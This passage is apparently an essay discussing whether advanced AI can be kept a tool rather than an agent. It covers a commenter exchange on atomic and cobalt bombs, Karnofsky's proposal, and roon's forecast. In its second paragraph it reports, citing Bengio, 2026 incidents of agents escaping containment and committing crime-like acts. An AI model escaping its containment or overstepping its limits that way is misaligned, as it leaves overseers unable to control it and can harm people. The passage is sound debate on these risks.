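Proving that advanced AI could not stay a tool would require showing that restraint is impossible, not merely unlikely. One commenter on Karnofsky's proposal argued that people always build what they are able to build, citing the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread extreme radioactive contamination. The second commenter added that the comparison might fail because a cobalt bomb needs a large industrial effort and a government behind it, while an agent might need only information and a powerful enough computer. Once capable models are widely available, a single programmer can write the loop that turns one into an AI agent. This makes it very difficult to keep *every* advanced AI as a tool, but it doesn't prevent a hospital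 or an army from keeping its own systems that way.

Whether people should keep AI as a tool depends on what they would gain and lose, so showing that agents sell better would not settle the question. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* cites incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment and did things that would be crimes if a human had done them. He has argued for a non-agentic alternative while warning that commercial and military competition favours agents, so he can accept much of roon's forecast and still think the outcome would be a disaster. Someone else might welcome agents because they could speed up medical research, and think that patients would die waiting for people to approve each step.
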